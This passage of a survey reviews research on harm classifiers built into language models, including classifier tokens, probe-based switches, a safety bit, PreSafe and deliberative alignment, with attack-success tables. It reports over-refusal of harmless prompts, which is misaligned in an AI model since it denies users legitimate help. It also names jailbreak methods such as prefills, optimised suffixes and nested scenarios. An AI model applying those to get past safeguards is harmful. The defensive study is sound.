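| | Further pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier token draws on | the whole text | the request, but not the response |
| Tokens that draw on the classifier token | none | the response, but not the request |

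The request tokens never draw on the classifier token, so the model processes the request as it did before. The response tokens do draw on it, so the verdict can influence the response even if the system takes no further action.

For Llama2-7B, the researchers first continued pretraining on Wikipedia text that the guard model Llama Guard 3 had labeled for harm. They then fine-tuned the model on 29,600 requests, half of them malicious. Without the continued pretraining, attacks succeeded only slightly more often. Li and Kim suggest that the automatic labels were too inaccurate to help much.

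### Re-checking while the model writes

The system recomputes the verdict during the response, and what the classifier token draws on depends on the verdicts so far:

- If it classified the request as malicious at the start, it draws on the request and the first 10 response tokens.
- If it classified the request as benign, it draws only on the latest 10 response tokens.
- If the verdict changes from benign to malicious partway through, it draws on a fixed window from 10 tokens before the change to 10 tokens after it. This gives the system a chance to withdraw the alarm if a single sensitive word caused it.

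If the verdict is malicious at the start, the system immediately inserts the opening of a refusal. If the verdict becomes malicious later, the system waits until it has stayed malicious for τ consecutive checks before inserting the opening, where τ is at most 3. In one example, an attacker requested a layered story as cover for a harmful question. The model started to write the story, then broke off mid-sentence and refused.

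Checking after every token would require a lot of computation. Li and Kim prefer a schedule that checks often at the beginning of the response and less and less often as it continues. This schedule performed about as well as constant checking and added less than 0.2 tokens of computation for each token generated.

The rules don't make it entirely clear how the token learns to judge responses. In fine-tuning it uses only requests, but during generation it often has to classify a short stretch of response without access to the request. The Llama model was at least trained on labelled Wikipedia text of every kind during pretraining. The researchers also applied the method to Mistral-7B-Instruct without the pretraining stage, so that model's judgments of its own responses had to generalise from requests.

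### Results for the classifier token

Li and Kim compared their Llama2-7B model with one fine-tuned on the same data without the token, the same model with added preference training (DPO) on a further dataset, and Meta's official chat model. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

| Attack | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and DPO | Official chat model | Classifier token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
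| Prefill, AdvBench | 92.7 | 12.1 | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| Prefill, HEx-PHI | 92.7 | 21.5 | 60.9 | 1.2 |
| Computer-optimised suffix | 41.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| Nested scenario | 38.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 2.0 |
| Persuasive wording | 17.4 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| Altered sampling settings, AdvBench | 89.0 | 0.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 |

The improvement over plain fine-tuning is very large. But preference training alone did as well as the token or slightly better on the last three attacks, so the token has a clear advantage over it only against prefills and optimised suffixes. The prefill result probably reflects the first check more than re-checking. The requests in AdvBench are plainly harmful, and the system can recognise them and insert a refusal whatever text the attacker has prefilled.

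Nested scenarios test the later checks, because the request looks innocent at first. In these scenarios p hovered around 0.5, and the result depended heavily on the settings. In an appendix, ASR was 2% when a single malicious verdict triggered a refusal (τ = 1), 6% with τ = 3 and 14% with τ = 5. The 2% in the main comparison matches the strictest setting. On Mistral, the token lowered ASR from 82% to 10% for nested scenarios and from 92.1% to 0.4% for AdvBench prefills.

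Li and Kim also compared the token with Qi and colleagues' deeper refusal training, which teaches a model to recover after a harmful opening. For prefills of 5 to 40 tokens, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 2.8% and 4.5% with that training and between 0.9% and 2.7% with the classifier token. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Li and Kim took the refusal training results from the earlier paper, which counted only the most harmful responses as successes. Still, refusal training had already achieved most of the reduction in attack success without an explicit judgment of harm.

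When Li and Kim left the token out of the input, their model complied with 1.15% of AdvBench's direct requests and 3.03% of HEx-PHI's, almost the same as the model fine-tuned without the token (1.15% and 3.33%). The joint training had apparently not made the model's own refusals any stronger, so the protection depends on running the classifier and acting on its output. But the researchers didn't repeat the jailbreaks without the token, and compliance with direct requests was already so low that it had little room to improve.

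The experiment is a less direct test of the dilution argument than it first appears, because the token model differs from the fine-tuned one in having a separate training target for harm, checking the response repeatedly, and inserting a refusal. A separate guard model with the same schedule of checks and the same inserted refusal might have done as well, but Li and Kim did not include one among their baselines. They found that the attack success rate rose when they removed either the attention rules for re-checking or the inserted refusal.

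The paper's largest omission is that none of its experiments measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Its only safety measures are ASR and how far into a response the system detects an attack. According to the appendices, a higher threshold or τ = 1 would probably cause more false refusals, but the paper doesn't count any. A system can easily reach an ASR near zero by refusing at the slightest sign of harm, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from greater caution.

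Li and Kim had three graphics cards and could not test models above 10 billion parameters. They also did not evaluate Llama's helpfulness, explaining that their training was too limited to match the official release. Llama kept its scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests, but they ran those tests without the token. Mistral kept most of its general ability, scoring 7.38 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, down from 7.56.

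### Re-inserting a token the model already knows

Li and Kim add a token and train the model to use it. *Any-Depth Alignment*, published in October 2025 by researchers at ByteDance and three universities, instead uses the assistant header, a set of tokens that chat models already have to introduce the model's turn. In refusal training, every refusal comes directly after this header. The researchers argue that the header therefore became closely tied to the decision to refuse, and that inserting it again mid-response makes the model reconsider whether to refuse.

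The method has two versions:

- In the generated check, the system pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It makes a temporary copy of the response, adds the assistant header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal to the user and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original response. This version needs no training.
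- In the probe version, the system adds the header but generates nothing. A linear probe reads the hidden state of one header token and stops the response if it detects harm. The model's weights stay unchanged, and only the probe needs training.

The researchers trained the probes on about 600,000 examples, made by cutting conversations at 25-token intervals. On held-out examples, probes on the header were more than 99.5% accurate across model families and consistently beat probes on the last word the model had written. In Llama-3.1-8B, the header's hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the response and became easier to separate as it continued. This fits HARC's evidence that a disguised request can leave little trace of harm until the model begins to comply.

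An analysis of Gemma 2 found a similar pattern on a single prompt. Internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive while the model continued a harmful text, then became active on the re-inserted header. The features came from a tool trained on the base version of Gemma 2, so the result is only suggestive evidence about the chat model.

### Results by length of prefill

To get long harmful responses for testing the method, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests. They used the start of its responses as prefills for other models and measured how often each model or defence refused to continue.

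Without the method, a 25-token prefill reduced refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% for most models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% at 100 tokens. With the generated check, Claude refused more than 95% of the time at prefills of up to 500 tokens, and at least 90% of the time on all four test sets at up to 2,500 tokens. The researchers couldn't use the probe on Claude because its interface doesn't expose hidden states. On the open models, the probe version kept refusals close to 100% at every length up to 2,500 tokens.

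The next table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The middle column averages four classes of jailbreak, with 50 requests each. In the last column, the first two rows count refusals the model wrote, and the other rows count alarms from the check.

| Defence | Refusals after a 500-token prefill, AdvBench (%) | Jailbreak ASR, AdvBench (%) | Refusals or alarms on safe XSTest prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
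| None | 0.4 | 76.5 | 14.0 |
| Deeper refusal training | 58.1 | 62.5 | 12.8 |
| Asking the model whether its response is harmful | 99.2 | 0.5 | 20.6 |
| Guard model: Llama Guard 4 | 94.6 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Guard model: Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Re-inserted header, generated check | 90.8 | 19.5 | 6.2 |
| Re-inserted header, probe | 100.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The probe has the best balance of the three measures, but users would see refusals more often than the 0.4% figure suggests, because the model would still refuse some safe prompts itself. Granite Guardian stopped slightly more jailbreaks, and did so on four of the five models tested. The probe's practical advantage over a guard model is speed, since it reuses computations the main model has already made. After 10,000 tokens of response, a check took about 25 milliseconds with the probe and nearly 500 with a guard model.

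The generated check works only as well as the model's refusal training. On AdvBench, it reduced the average jailbreak success rate from 72% to 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 95% to 31.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 98% to 60% for Ministral-8B. The probe reduced it to 5% or less for all three. The header's hidden state in Qwen and Ministral therefore contained a usable judgment that the models often did not turn into a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found the same gap between recognising harmful requests and refusing them.

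The near-perfect prefill results call for some caution because the harmful responses used to train the probes and the prefills used to test them both came from a GPT model modified to comply. The probes could have learned that model's writing style, much as the probes examined by Wang and colleagues learned the wording of their datasets. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the jailbreak tests each model wrote the harmful text itself and the probe still caught nearly all of it.

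After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe on Gemma-2-9B still stopped more than 99% of 100-token prefills, whereas 50 steps cut the more deeply trained model's refusal rate from 90% to 10%. But after 500 steps of the same fine-tuning, one class of automatically written jailbreak succeeded against the probe 50% of the time, up from 2%. An operator who fine-tunes a model would therefore have to retest the probe, and perhaps retrain it, even if the new training data are harmless.

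## How can a classifier or switch inside the network carry the judgment?

Researchers can attach a small classifier to a model's hidden states to judge harm, so the verdict doesn't need its own token. Methods differ in how they use the classifier's output. In ShieldHead, the classifier only scores the text. SafeSwitch uses the score to replace the layer that chooses the next word, and Safe Transformer feeds a yes-or-no verdict into the upper half of the network. PreSafe, a training method for reasoning models, uses a classifier to adjust the network during training and then removes the classifier.

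### Scoring the text without changing it

The last layer of a language model is its output head, which turns the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, added an auxiliary head beside it. If hᵢ is the final hidden state of token i, the auxiliary head computes

pᵢ = softmax(f(hᵢ)),

where f is a small neural network and pᵢ holds two probabilities, one for safe and one for unsafe. Both heads read the same hidden state, so the system gets a new score for the text so far with every token. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each token took 48 milliseconds to generate and 0.4 milliseconds to score. A separate guard model usually runs only after the response is complete, when the user may already have read something harmful.

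Training such a head requires labels for individual tokens, and no public dataset had them. Xuan and colleagues used about 38,000 exchanges from the WildGuardTrain dataset, which labels each prompt and each response as a whole. Copying the label "unsafe" to every token of a harmful response would teach the head that words such as "the" and "are" are dangerous. The researchers therefore correct the labels during training. For each class, the system keeps a prototype, which is a running average of the hidden states that the head classifies most confidently. It then moves each token's label towards the prototype that the token resembles:

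Y_new = m · Y_old + (1 − m) · s.

Y is the label, expressed as two probabilities, and s measures the token's similarity to the two prototypes. The weight m falls from 0.98 to 0.5 during training, so the unreliable early prototypes have little influence. The full training loss is

L = L_prompt + L_response + λ · L_token,

where the first two terms score the head's verdicts on the whole prompt and the whole response, and λ sets the weight of the token labels.

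With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, token labels improved the head's score only after they were corrected. Its average F1 score on prompts was 76.7% without token labels, 75.8% with uncorrected ones and 78.1% with corrected ones. A five-layer head scored 4.7% higher than a single-layer one, so a simple linear probe may miss part of the signal.

When built on Gemma-2-9B, ShieldHead had an average F1 of 79.3% on three sets of prompts and 84.3% on two sets of responses. WildGuard, a guard model built on the same model and trained on the same dataset, scored 77.1% and 82.9%. A head on a chat model can therefore judge harm about as well as a separate model of the same size, with a small fraction of the computation. GPT-4, given a few examples, did better on the responses in the BeaverTails dataset, scoring 88.5% compared with ShieldHead's 80.0%.

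The evidence for individual tokens is weaker. Two annotators labelled the 2,694 tokens of 30 exchanges, and ShieldHead's F1 on them was 84.7%. But the annotators marked every token after an unsafe one in the same text as unsafe, so 65% of the tokens were labelled unsafe. A classifier that labelled every token unsafe would have scored about 79%. Still, some examples suggest that the head takes context into account. It gave "steal" a high risk score in a user's prompt and a low one in a response that said stealing was "not permissible".

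ShieldHead's score affects the answer only if an operator adds a rule, such as stopping the response when the score passes a threshold. Xuan and colleagues tested no such rule, so their results measure classification and provide little evidence about resistance to jailbreaks. A newer system, *SafeSpec* (2026), uses a two-layer head on an unmodified model to score each candidate segment of a response in the context of the text before it.

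### Switching to a second output head

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, use the score to change what the model writes. They had noticed that, in the deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the boundary between safe and unsafe requests was almost at right angles to the boundary between harmful requests the model refused and those it answered. Zhao and colleagues similarly found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

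Since a harmful response requires both a harmful request and a model that complies, Han and colleagues trained a probe for each condition. The system multiplies their outputs:

p_unsafe = p_harmful × p_comply.

Suppose p_harmful is 0.95 for a plainly harmful request, but the model is about to refuse, so p_comply is 0.1. The product is 0.095, and the system doesn't intervene. A single probe trained to predict harmful responses directly had an F1 score at least 4% worse.

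The harm probe is most accurate at the end of the request and gets worse once the model starts writing, because the new words aren't part of the request. The compliance probe is more accurate once the response has begun. SafeSwitch therefore takes its harm estimate before the response begins and its compliance estimate after the first three tokens of the response. The combined F1 score was above 90% on Llama and above 87% on all four models tested.

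The result determines which output head the model uses:

P(next token) = softmax(T_R · h) if p_unsafe > 0.5,
P(next token) = softmax(T · h) otherwise.

Here h is the final hidden state, T is the original output head, and T_R is a refusal head. The researchers made the refusal head by fine-tuning the original one on refusals written by GPT-4, each with an explanation suited to the request. They left the other layers unchanged, so they trained less than 6% of the model's parameters. With the refusal head, the share of Llama's refusals that gave a reason and a constructive suggestion rose from 33% to 70%.

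### How much the switch contributes

Han and colleagues also tested each model with the refusal head permanently on, which helps separate the probes' effect from the head's. Each cell in the table gives figures for the original model, the model with the refusal head always on, and SafeSwitch, in that order. SORRY-Bench covers 45 kinds of harmful request and 20 jailbreak techniques. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to one by GPT-4.

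| Model | Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered (%) | Safe XSTest prompts answered (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 / 2.3 / 6.6 | 73.5 / 36.5 / 62.5 | 32.6 / 17.2 / 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 / 2.8 / 11.1 | 70.5 / 40.5 / 61.5 | 37.9 / 20.1 / 34.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8 / 2.0 / 9.0 | 74.0 / 30.0 / 54.0 | 28.6 / 16.1 / 27.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9 / 0.8 / 7.6 | 79.0 / 2.0 / 55.5 | 37.7 / 3.6 / 32.2 |

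SafeSwitch prevented most of the harmful answers and kept most of the model's quality on ordinary tasks. But it also made the model answer fewer safe XSTest prompts, lowering the share by 9 to 23.5 percentage points.

On three of the four models tested, SafeSwitch's refusal head alone separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as the full system. A measure of separation from signal detection theory, d′, can be calculated by treating SORRY-Bench and XSTest as the harmful and harmless halves of a single test. With the head always on, d′ was about 1.6 for Llama, 1.7 for Qwen and 1.5 for Yi. With SafeSwitch it was 1.8, 1.5 and 1.4. The probes mainly made these three models less cautious. On Ministral the probes were essential, because the always-on head refused almost everything (d′ was 0.4, against 1.6 with SafeSwitch). This calculation is rough, since the two benchmarks differ in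 more than harmfulness. The AlpacaEval scores are clearer evidence for the probes, because keeping the head always on seriously reduced all four models' performance on ordinary instructions.

The low SORRY-Bench figures also depend on the training data, because the refusal head was trained on refusals of that benchmark's own instructions. When Han and colleagues trained the head only on instructions from another benchmark, TrustLLM, the Llama version of SafeSwitch answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%, which is still about half the original model's rate.

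An earlier version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), examined the probes' mistakes. The probes often missed harmful requests on subjects they did not treat as sensitive, such as promoting a religion, and harmful requests placed among several harmless ones. The harm probe also wrongly flagged factual questions about historical events, questions about violent games and films, and sensitive words used in ordinary situations. In one case, the compliance probe wrongly predicted that the model would comply with a harmful request, perhaps because the request also asked for an unusual style of speech. Having two probes makes such errors easier to trace, because an operator can see which estimate was wrong.

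Han and colleagues suspect that some of the errors arise because the probes read only one token's hidden state and so miss information in earlier tokens. *Detecting What Queries Seek* argues instead that the hidden states passed between layers mix too many kinds of information to be a reliable trigger, so its method reads the output of the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Both designs intervene selectively because pushing a model towards refusal on every request makes it refuse many harmless ones.

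### Putting a safety bit in the middle of the network

Feng and colleagues criticise SafeSwitch for leaving the probe outside the process that generates the text, where someone could bypass or remove it. Their Safe Transformer makes the verdict part of that process. They built it by inserting new modules between the lower and upper halves of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

The lower layers first compute a hidden state for each token of the request. An encoder then lets every token draw on the whole request, including the tokens after it, which ordinary layers don't allow. From the encoder's output h′, a linear layer computes a list of numbers for each token:

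z = W_out · LayerNorm(h′) = (z₀, z₁, …, z_H).

The first number determines the safety bit:

s = 1 if z₀ > 0, and s = 0 otherwise.

Each token has its own z₀, so the system needs a rule for reaching one verdict on the request. Feng and colleagues tried the last token's value and the average over all tokens, with almost the same results. The safety bit s then stays fixed for the whole response, unlike Li and Kim's classifier token, which is recomputed, so s can't react to harm that appears only as the model writes.

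The remaining numbers, z₁ to z_H, define a second code, u. Another linear layer turns the two codes into a vector r = W_in · [s, u], which reaches the upper layers through an attention step:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,  with Q = hW_Q, K = rW_K and V = rW_V.

The queries Q come from the ordinary hidden states h, and the keys K and values V come from r. In effect, this makes the verdict available to each token before the upper layers run.

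When the model is in use, the system picks u at random, so u contains no information about the request. Feng and colleagues describe u as the channel for the request's meaning and call the inserted modules an information bottleneck, but the content must reach the upper layers through the ordinary hidden states. Their own test of u fits this reading. With ten different random codes, the model gave the same answer every time when asked for the capital of France and nine different answers when asked for three tips for staying healthy, so the code changed the wording but not the substance. Because the upper layers still receive the ordinary hidden states, they can also form an implicit judgment of harm that disagrees with the bit.

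### Two stages of training

The first stage teaches the new modules to classify requests, while the original model stays frozen. Feng and colleagues used 18,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset as safe examples and 18,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe ones. The main part of the loss compares the verdict at each of the T tokens with the label y, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe:

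L_sup = −(1/T) · Σₜ [y · log σ(z₀,ₜ) + (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(z₀,ₜ))].

A second term, L_KL, keeps each of the other bits close to an even chance of being 0 or 1.

In the second stage, the upper layers learn to obey the bit. The researchers took 9,000 Alpaca-GPT4 prompts and paired each with two responses. With s = 1, the prompt "What are the benefits of using a data visualization tool?" came with a helpful answer. With s = 0, the same prompt came with "This is something I cannot assist with", one of 12 standard refusals. The loss is the usual one for predicting text, except that the correct value of the bit, s\*, is part of the input:

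L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, s\*).

The prompt x is identical in both examples, so the model can tell which response to produce only from the bit. The bit therefore controls the model's behaviour, whereas a classifier trained on ordinary data might learn a signal that correlates with refusals without causing them.

All the prompts in the second stage came from the dataset of ordinary instructions that supplied the safe examples in the first stage. The model was trained to refuse harmless requests when s = 0, but never to answer harmful ones when s = 1. This probably explains why it still refuses many unsafe prompts with the bit fixed at 1. This is useful for safety, because someone who gains control of the bit still faces the original model's refusals.

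### Fewer successful attacks, many more false alarms

Feng and colleagues tested the model on three sets of harmful questions, each in four forms: asked directly, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, inside a written conversation, and with an added suffix. The average attack success rate fell from 24.1% for the original model to about 2.2%.

The more favourable range in the paper's abstract, 0–0.7%, holds for two of the three question sets. On the third, AdversarialQA, attacks with an added suffix succeeded 18.6% to 20.4% of the time, depending on the rule for setting the bit. The researchers suggest that these questions differ from the training data and that the suffix shifts z₀. The same attack succeeded 29.6% of the time against the original model and only 5.8% of the time against a version fine-tuned without the bit.

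The abstract also calls the fine-tuned version a safety baseline, but that version was fine-tuned only on the 9,000 helpful answers, so its only examples of refusals came from Llama's original training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a safety bit works better than refusal training on the same 18,000 unsafe prompts.

XSTest shows how the model achieved its low ASR. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it.

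| Version | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Safe prompts answered (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 42.0 | 94.8 | 68.4 |
| Fine-tuned on helpful answers | 55.0 | 84.8 | 69.9 |
| Safety bit set automatically, from the last token | 99.5 | 32.8 | 66.2 |
| Safety bit fixed at 1 | 39.0 | 95.2 | 67.1 |
| Safety bit fixed at 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

The automatic bit raised correct refusals from 84 to 199 out of 200 prompts, but it also raised false refusals from 13 to 168 out of 250. At the threshold the researchers chose, its balanced accuracy was about 66%, against about 68% for the original model. With only 450 prompts, that difference is too small to mean much, so the explicit verdict was no more accurate overall than the original model's refusals.

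The safety bit does better on d′, scoring about 2.0 against 1.4 for the original model. The two measures give different results because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold in use, while d′ tries to remove its effect. A less cautious threshold might therefore have given a better balance. An operator could lower the threshold by setting s to 1 whenever z₀ is above some negative number, but Feng and colleagues report results only for a threshold of zero.

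On test data from the same sources as its training data, the classifier's average z₀ was about +17 for safe prompts and −14 for unsafe ones, with almost no overlap. The contrast with its XSTest results resembles what Wang and colleagues found for probes. The safe examples were everyday instructions, so the classifier could do well in training by reacting to alarming words and subjects. Feng and colleagues also labeled a prompt unsafe if it had led to at least one unsafe response in the source dataset, so harmless questions could be labeled unsafe.

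This weakness doesn't seem to come from reading the verdict inside the network. On the XSTest prompts, Xuan and colleagues report an F1 score of 95.1% for ShieldHead with a 9-billion-parameter model, while the refusals from Safe Transformer's automatic bit work out to about 70%. The two systems differ in model size, training data and the layer they read, so the comparison can't identify the cause. It does show that a tighter link between verdict and answer doesn't make the verdict more accurate. A false alarm leaves the answer unchanged in ShieldHead but causes a refusal in Safe Transformer unless someone changes the bit by hand.

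The new modules also lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 36.1% to 24.0%, and on the general knowledge test MMLU from 46.2% to 41.7%. Feng and colleagues attribute the loss in mathematics partly to training data without any mathematics. But the version fine-tuned on the same helpful answers without the bit still scored 33.6% on GSM8K, so the data can explain only about 2.5 of the 12 points. The added modules or the training to refuse on command must account for most of the rest. A model with 1 billion parameters has little capacity to spare, and the researchers tested no larger one.

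### Why reasoning models may need an earlier verdict

A reasoning model's judgment can also fail during the long trace it writes between reading a request and answering it. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were far safer with reasoning off than on. The table also includes PreSafe, the training method they developed in response. StrongReject and WildJailbreak are sets of harmful requests, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

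| Model | Version | StrongReject ASR (%) | WildJailbreak ASR (%) | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Reasoning on | 70.9 | 79.6 | 50.0 |
| 7B | Reasoning off | 3.1 | 24.8 | 19.3 |
| 7B | PreSafe, reasoning on | 3.4 | 24.4 | 46.0 |
| 8B | Reasoning on | 32.3 | 71.1 | 40.0 |
| 8B | Reasoning off | 3.6 | 27.0 | 14.0 |
| 8B | PreSafe, reasoning on | 0.0 | 20.8 | 47.3 |
| 14B | Reasoning on | 53.7 | 66.8 | 56.7 |
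| 14B | Reasoning off | 0.5 | 14.5 | 21.1 |
| 14B | PreSafe, reasoning on | 0.1 | 1.8 | 49.3 |

Turning reasoning off permanently would make the models much worse at mathematics. But the comparison suggests that the same weights can support better harm judgments than the models show when they reason. As Chen and colleagues lowered the limit on the length of the reasoning trace, the attack success rate on StrongReject fell steadily. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high until the trace was almost gone.

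These results don't establish that the model's reasoning leads it to comply, because turning on reasoning may change the decision from the outset. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the traces of four reasoning models rarely changed a decision that was already evident near the start.

### Training with a judge and then removing it

PreSafe tries to transfer the safer judgment to the model that reasons. It works in four steps:

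1. The researchers give a set of requests to a safer "teacher" model and record whether it refuses each one. The teacher can be the same model with reasoning off.
2. They train a small text classifier, based on the older language model BERT, to predict these refusals. It can then label many more requests without running the teacher again.
3. They attach an auxiliary head to the reasoning model and train the two together, so that the head's output matches the classifier's.
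4. They discard both the classifier and the head, and deploy the reasoning model alone.

In the third step, the system takes the final-layer hidden states of the request's tokens, before any reasoning begins, and averages them into one vector z. The head turns this vector into a probability of refusal, p = σ(w · z + b). If q is the probability given by the BERT classifier, the loss is

L = L_task + λ · L_align,  with L_align = −mean[q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)].

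L_task is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. It trains the model to reason and then answer harmless requests, and to refuse harmful ones immediately, without a reasoning trace. The weight λ is 0.5. The main difference from ShieldHead is that L_align also updates the reasoning model's parameters, while ShieldHead's training changes only the head. To reduce L_align, the model has to represent the request in a way that makes refusal easy to predict.

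Chen and colleagues trained six reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. The figures from these main experiments differ from those in the table above because all six models learned from the same pair of teachers and a different model judged the responses. ASR fell from 26.0–67.0% to 2.9–7.1% on StrongReject, and from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8% on WildJailbreak, where about one attack in five still succeeded. ASR on WildJailbreak rose sharply at sampling temperatures above 0.8, where the model is more likely to pick a token other than the most probable one.

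### What the auxiliary head adds to refusal training

To isolate the head's effect, Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model again with the same recipe but set λ to zero, which leaves ordinary refusal training. They could then compare refusal training with and without a separate target for harm.

| 7B model | StrongReject ASR (%) | WildJailbreak ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.0 | 64.4 |
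| Refusal training alone (λ = 0) | 11.2 | 53.6 |
| Refusal training with the head | 5.4 | 18.8 |

Refusal training alone brought most of the improvement on StrongReject's direct requests. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, it achieved little, and the head made a large difference. Li and Kim's dilution argument predicts this pattern. The result is also better evidence for the argument than their own classifier token, because the PreSafe model runs without extra checks or inserted refusals, so any benefit must come from what training did to the weights.

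The improvement might come from the extra information in the head's second set of labels, which are derived from the teachers, and not from having a separate target. Chen and colleagues also tried passing on a teacher's behaviour by training the model to match the token probabilities of its own reasoning-off state. This worked less well, so extra information is less likely to explain the whole improvement. A more serious gap is that they don't report how often the version without the head refused harmless requests, so part of the fall from 53.6% to 18.8% could reflect greater caution. The experiment also covers only one model.

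The complete method refused between 7.0% and 13.8% of 500 harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset, compared with 4.0% to 16.8% for the original models. The rate rose on four of the six models, most clearly on the 7B DeepSeek model, from 4.0% to 11.4%. It fell on the two Qwen3 models, from 16.8% to 10.4% on the smaller and from 11.8% to 10.8% on the larger. R2D, a method that trains models to reason about safety, refused between 37.2% and 71.8% of the same requests. But these requests were everyday instructions, not prompts chosen to look dangerous, so refusing around 10% of them is a considerable drawback. The paper does not test borderline prompts like those in XSTest.

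### A judgment that no one can read in use

PreSafe's judgment is explicit only during training, when the head produces a number between 0 and 1 for every request, separately from the response, and the loss penalises that number directly. The deployed model produces no such number, so an overseer has to infer its judgment from whether it refuses or starts to reason, as with any refusal-trained model. In one respect the overseer sees less than before, because a harmful request now gets an immediate refusal without a reasoning trace.

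Chen and colleagues compared the weights before and after the training, and found the largest changes in the feed-forward networks of the deeper layers. This shows where the training changed the model most, but it doesn't explain why the model refused a particular request or allow anyone to correct a mistaken verdict.

Developers could keep the head instead of discarding it. It is a single linear layer that reads hidden states the model already computes, so it would add almost no computation, and it could report a score for each request as ShieldHead does. It's unclear whether that score would be trustworthy, because Chen and colleagues don't report how accurately the head classifies requests or how often its output agrees with what the finished model does. The head and the refusals are trained on related labels, but the model writes its response through the ordinary output head, so the score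 and the response could disagree on the disguised requests for which an overseer would most want a warning.

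## How is a model trained to reason about harm before it answers?

PreSafe trains a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests without writing a trace. Other methods instead train the model to consider harm in its trace and state a verdict there before it answers. These methods differ in whether the model judges the request, the steps of its own reasoning or a draft of its answer, and in whether it learns a written policy to judge by.

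### Learning a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that the company had used on its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI argues that a refusal-trained model has to respond at once, with no time to think about a borderline request. The model also has to infer the rules from labelled examples, a complaint close to Li and Kim's dilution argument. Deliberative alignment trains the model on the rules themselves:

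1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They give the model a set of requests, each with the text of the safety policy for that category of request. The model writes a reasoning trace that refers to the policy, and then a response. A reward model that can also consult the policy scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
3. They delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining requests, traces and responses. To reproduce the traces, the model now has to recall the policy.
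4. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new responses, and the model learns to reason in ways that earn higher scores.

Developers can also use written rules in RLHF, or in Constitutional AI, where an AI model gives the feedback. In both methods, the rules only help to label the training data, and the model never learns their text. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, explains that the final step of deliberative alignment resembles RLHF with an AI judge in place of human labellers. The judge scores the responses. Penalising the reasoning would be risky, because the model might learn to hide it.

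OpenAI published a trace in which o1 receives a coded request for advice on hiding from the police. The model decodes the request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, identifies the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and concludes that it must refuse. Unlike a refusal token or a safety bit, the trace shows which rule the model applied.

### What OpenAI reported for o1

In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, which answers without a reasoning trace. An automatic grader judged the responses.

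| Test | Measure | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | No unsafe output | 99 | 100 |
| Standard requests | Harmless requests answered | 91 | 93 |
| Challenging requests | No unsafe output | 71.3 | 92 |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat | No unsafe output | 94.5 | 98 |
| XSTest | Safe prompts answered | 92.4 | 94 |
| Requests with images | No unsafe output | 99 | 96 |
| Requests with images | Harmless requests answered | 48 | 96 |

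On text, o1 was safer than GPT-4o and refused slightly fewer harmless requests. With images, it refused far fewer harmless requests but produced unsafe output 4% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. The o1 models also resisted jailbreaks better, most clearly on StrongReject, where OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of the attacks on each request.

These results don't isolate the effect of deliberation, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training. According to the system card, o1 also inherited OpenAI's earlier refusal training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that the jailbreaks in these tests were essentially designed against models without deliberative alignment, so attackers might find new ones that work against the reasoning.

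Results on open models were more modest. *STAIR* (2025), which proposes a different form of safety reasoning, reports safety scores for two open reasoning models before and after deliberative alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer. On direct StrongReject requests, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model improved from 0.56 to 0.98 and OpenO1 from 0.68 to 0.90. The gains were smaller on two classes of jailbreak, where the DeepSeek model improved from 0.30 to 0.58 and from 0.36 to 0.59, and OpenO1 only from 0.34 to 0.38 and from 0.35 to 0.44. Both models kept almost all of their accuracy on school mathematics.

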